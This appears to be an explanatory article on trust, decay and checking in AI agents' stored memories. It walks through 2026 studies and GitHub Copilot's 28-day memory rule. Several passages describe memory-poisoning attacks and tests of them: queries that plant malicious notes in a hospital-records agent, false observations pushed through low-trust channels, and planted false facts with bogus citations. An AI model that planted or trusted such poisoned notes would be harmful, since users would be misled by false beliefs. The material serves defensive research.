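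The table shows success on all the steps where maintenance mattered, with at most 12 checking actions per 100 steps.

| Policy | Success |
|---|---|
| No checks | 51.1% |
| Withhold every outdated note, using perfect knowledge of which ones are outdated | 53.8% |
| Check eagerly, without weighing the value against the cost | 61.9% |
| ERRAND | 71.9% |

The policy in the second row withholds outdated notes, as deletion would, and identifies them better than any decay rule could. It still gained less than 3 points. When the agent used a note under this policy, it succeeded more often than with ERRAND (70.9% against 57.8%), but it often had no note to use. Checking a note can replace its outdated value with the current one, which deletion can't do.

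Time alone was a poor guide to what needed checking. When ERRAND ranked notes only by age, success fell by 6.6 points. A schedule based on published estimates of how fast facts change reached 68.3% when the world changed as expected, but only 46.7% when it didn't. Halving trust every 30 days, as in the shop example, is a schedule of this kind. ERRAND also updated its estimate without a separate check when an ordinary task happened to test a note.

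All 26 notes were true at the start, so Wu and colleagues tested fading trust only on stale notes. Their formula would treat a note that was false from the start as probably true unless something gave it a low initial score.

### Where the first score comes from

*Memory Poisoning Attack and Defense on Memory Based LLM-Agents* (Devarangadi Sunil, Sinha and colleagues, 2026) describes a defence that uses trust scores to protect an agent that answers questions from hospital records. A model scores each candidate note on criteria such as whether its code is safe and relevant to the question, and further tests adjust the score. The system stores only notes that score high enough. Trust in a note then declines as it ages, and when the system retrieves examples, it ignores notes below a threshold rather than rechecking them.

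The researchers expected planted notes to lose influence as they aged, but their results can't show whether this happens. They tested the defence against 101 queries that tried to plant false notes. With GPT-4o-mini, it rejected all 23 candidate notes, including harmless ones, so there were no notes left to decay. With Gemini 2.0 Flash, it accepted 82 of 151 candidates and gave all 82 a score of 1.0, although 54 of them were malicious. In a simulated retrieval with a threshold of 0.5, the filter excluded none of the 82.

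The paper never compared the defence with and without decay. Even over a longer period, decay could hardly have separated the notes' trust scores, because they all started at 1.0.

Singh (2026), in *When Does Belief-Based Agent Memory Help?*, objects to inferring trust from content at all, because whoever writes a text can make it sound reliable. Singh's scoring model gave confidently worded false statements an average score of 0.96, compared with 0.25 for hedged ones. Singh wrote the statements and built the scorer, so the result shows only that a scorer can be fooled this way. Confident wording can also mislead when there is no attacker. The note "Supplier B does not ship on Fridays" sounds certain, even if the agent inferred it from one failed order.

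Singh would base trust on where a statement came from:

trust = the smaller of (trust in the origin) and (trust suggested by the wording)

Hesitant wording can lower a note's trust score, but confident wording can't raise it above the limit for the note's source. In a simulation, four trusted observations established a fact, and an attacker then added up to 50 false ones through a channel with a trust of 0.2. The false value never replaced the true one. With 50 false observations, it did so every time when the system instead kept the latest value, went by majority, or trusted confident wording.

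This result follows partly from the arithmetic. With two possible values, an observation with trust r multiplies the odds of the value it reports by r/(1 − r). When r is 0.2, this factor is 0.25, so each repetition of a false value makes it less likely. Singh found that the protection fails once trust in the channel exceeds about 0.55.

The same rule blocks true corrections from sources with low trust. When Singh sent true corrections through a channel with a trust of 0.3, accuracy fell from 100% to 54% on average. False statements got past the rule every time they arrived through a tool the agent trusted. To prevent that, a system has to track where the tool got its information. Singh describes this kind of tracking but did not build it.

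Derived notes raise the same problem even without an attacker. If the agent's own conclusions count as a trusted origin, "supplier B is unreliable" could get more trust than the Friday note it came from. A derived note should therefore start with no more trust than its least trusted essential source. Singh's system also gradually moves unconfirmed beliefs back towards uncertainty, but the experiments don't show whether this helps.

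### Keeping the evidence within reach

A low score is more useful if the agent can look up why it believed the note. *Don't Just Trust Your Memory* (Lee, Choi et al., 2026) examined 355 failures from five memory systems, all on tasks that an agent had solved in all three of its attempts without memory. A language model judged the cause of each failure.

| Cause of the failure | Number |
|---|---|
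| The note was wrong | 70 |
| The note was valid but didn't apply to this task | 41 |
| The agent misused a valid note | 45 |
| The agent followed one note and missed a better one | 28 |
| No link to any note | 171 |

Wrong notes were thus the most common cause of memory-related failures, but they accounted for only a fifth of all failures. Nearly half of the total had no visible connection to memory, which is plausible because an agent's success varies from one attempt to the next.

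One wrong note was about a household task in which the agent had to examine an object under a lamp. According to the note, the task was complete once the object was beside the lit lamp. The record of the attempt that produced the note contradicted this, but an agent with only the note couldn't detect the error.

The WikiTrace system links each short lesson to an explanation of why the original attempt succeeded or failed, and to the full record of that attempt. It instructs the agent to open these sources if a lesson lacks detail, conflicts with another lesson or came from a failed attempt, and again whenever an action fails.

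Across eight sets of tasks, the agent averaged 79.5 without memory, 87.0 with the lessons alone, and 90.2 with the lessons and their sources. It failed 6.5% of previously solved tasks with the lessons alone and 4.5% with the sources as well. Wrong lessons caused 15 of the examined failures without the sources and 7 with them. The cost per task was 1.17 times as high.

In runs where the agent opened a source, doing so changed its plan 43% of the time. However, WikiTrace also did better in runs where the agent opened no sources. The agent reported using fewer lessons in those runs, so some of the gain may come from an instruction that made it more selective.

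WikiTrace has no trust score and never lets a lesson fade, but in its runs, a problem during the task was a good reason to look at the evidence. Runs in which the agent opened a source after a problem beat the lessons-only version by 10.4 points, compared with 3.7 points for runs in which it opened one when nothing had gone wrong. A system with fading trust could check a note when it is old or when something unexpected happens. Waiting for something unexpected wouldn't help with the Friday note, because buying elsewhere works and the agent never runs into a problem.

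Lee and colleagues point out that a link lets an agent check a lesson but doesn't verify it. The original record may be misleading, as the failed Friday order was.

### Agents often check the wrong notes

Nakayashiki (2026), in *When Stale Constraints Go Unchecked*, gave language models six inherited notes and let them look up the sources of two before making a decision. One note ruled out an option based on evidence that a newer record had withdrawn. The models looked up that note's source in only about a fifth of cases, and roughly three quarters of their decisions followed the outdated note.

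In one scenario, similar to the shop's, a note warned against a cheap supplier because of unreliable deliveries, but two later quarters of delivery data showed that this reason no longer held. In the corrected version of this scenario, the models followed the current data in 36 of 150 decisions when they chose what to check, and in 146 of 150 when the software used one of the two checks on the crucial note.

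The researcher knew which note was crucial, but a real system wouldn't. In another experiment, though, a general instruction to prefer notes that state a limit on a possible option worked nearly as well. Adding the date of the latest source record to every note did not clearly change what the models checked. Showing an agent a trust score and relying on the agent to act on it may therefore be a mistake. Software that requires a check when the score falls below a threshold seems safer.

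The right threshold depends on the action. *When Is a Memory Safe Enough to Act On?* (Wang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a delivery address stored sixty days ago. An agent might reasonably use it without checking it to send printed documents, but not to send something valuable.

Their decision rule leads to three different answers for the same note. Suppose there is a 30% chance that the address is wrong, refusing to ship costs $10, and a check is right 80% of the time.

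| Loss if the address is wrong | Best decision |
|---|---|
| $15 | Ship without a check, since neither result would change the decision |
| $50 | Check first, if the check costs less than about $3.20 |
| $500 | Refuse without a check |

In the last case, the address still has a 10% chance of being wrong after a successful check, so acting on it has an expected loss of about $48. A check isn't worth running if the action would still be too risky after the check succeeds.

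In one simulated set of tools, a system based on this rule spent 33.9% less on checks than a less adaptive policy with the same information, and neither approved a harmful action. The results were less tidy in AppWorld, the simulated set of everyday apps:

| Policy | Tasks completed | Runs with a harmful action |
|---|---|---|
| Never check | 35.5% | 19.5% |
| Always check | 11.0% | 8.5% |
| Check according to the stakes | 28.0% | 10.0% |

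Checking everything prevented slightly more harm, but the agent completed fewer than a third as many tasks as it did without checks. Checking according to the stakes is a much better compromise, though it still has a real drawback.

### GitHub Copilot's 28-day rule

GitHub Copilot, a programming assistant, combines expiry with checks. GitHub announced in January that Copilot's memories expire after 28 days (*Agentic memory for GitHub Copilot is in public preview*, 2026). In March, the company turned the memory feature on by default for individual subscribers (*Copilot Memory now on by default for Pro and Pro+ users*, 2026).

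According to GitHub's documentation, Copilot deletes any stored fact or preference that goes unused for 28 days, and the timer may restart when Copilot successfully validates and uses an entry. This is still hard deletion, but reading a fact about the code is not enough to renew it; Copilot must also verify it.

*Building an agentic memory system for GitHub Copilot* (GitHub, 2026) describes a system that stores each fact about a body of code with citations to specific lines. One such fact is that a version number must match in three files. Before using a fact, the agent checks the cited lines. If they support the fact, the agent can store it again with a new date. If they contradict it, the instructions encourage the agent to store a corrected version. GitHub found that these few extra reads caused no significant delay.

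GitHub tested this by planting false facts that contradicted the code, with citations to irrelevant or nonexistent lines. It reports that the agents consistently noticed the contradictions and corrected the facts, but gives no numbers. These errors were fairly easy to catch. An agent that makes an honest mistake is more likely to cite a relevant line and draw the wrong conclusion from it.

In trials, real developers accepted 90% of the code changes that Copilot proposed with memory and 83% of those it proposed without memory. Feedback on its code reviews was positive 77% of the time with memory and 75% without. These are good results for the memory system as a whole, but GitHub didn't test the 28-day limit or the checks separately.

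The rule suits facts about code, because the agent can usually find a deleted fact again by reading the files. It would suit the shop less well, since supplier C's tax rule comes up only twice a year. A user who wants to remove a wrong entry sooner has to delete it in GitHub's settings. Asking the agent to forget the entry only downvotes it, according to the documentation for VS Code, Microsoft's code editor.

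### Beliefs that are hard to check

Copilot also stores users' preferences, which it cannot check against the code. According to GitHub's documentation, Copilot uses its "best judgment" to confirm that a preference still applies. If confirming a preference restarts the timer, a mistaken one could last as long as Copilot keeps judging it plausible.

A model that checks its own note may well repeat the original mistake. Asadolahi and colleagues prove that a check can correct overrated memories only if it tracks the truth and doesn't share the errors of the original grading. In their tests, regrading by a stronger model or one from a different family wasn't independent enough. A reply from supplier B would be, because it doesn't depend on what the agent already believes.

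Some notes are too vague to verify with a single check. The agent can ask whether supplier B ships on Fridays, but "supplier B is unreliable" has no obvious test. The agent would have to replace it with something more specific, such as the share of orders that arrived late, or go back to the evidence and find that one order had failed. Other notes describe events that left no record. If neither the shop nor the bank had kept a record of the payment error, nobody could later establish why the order had failed.

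Letting trust in a note fade can stop the agent from treating an old guess as established, though it can't settle whether the guess is right. The agent could still use the note when little is at stake, and otherwise ask a person or decline to act. If an old note lists a penicillin allergy and the patient can't be reached, low trust in the note doesn't justify giving penicillin.
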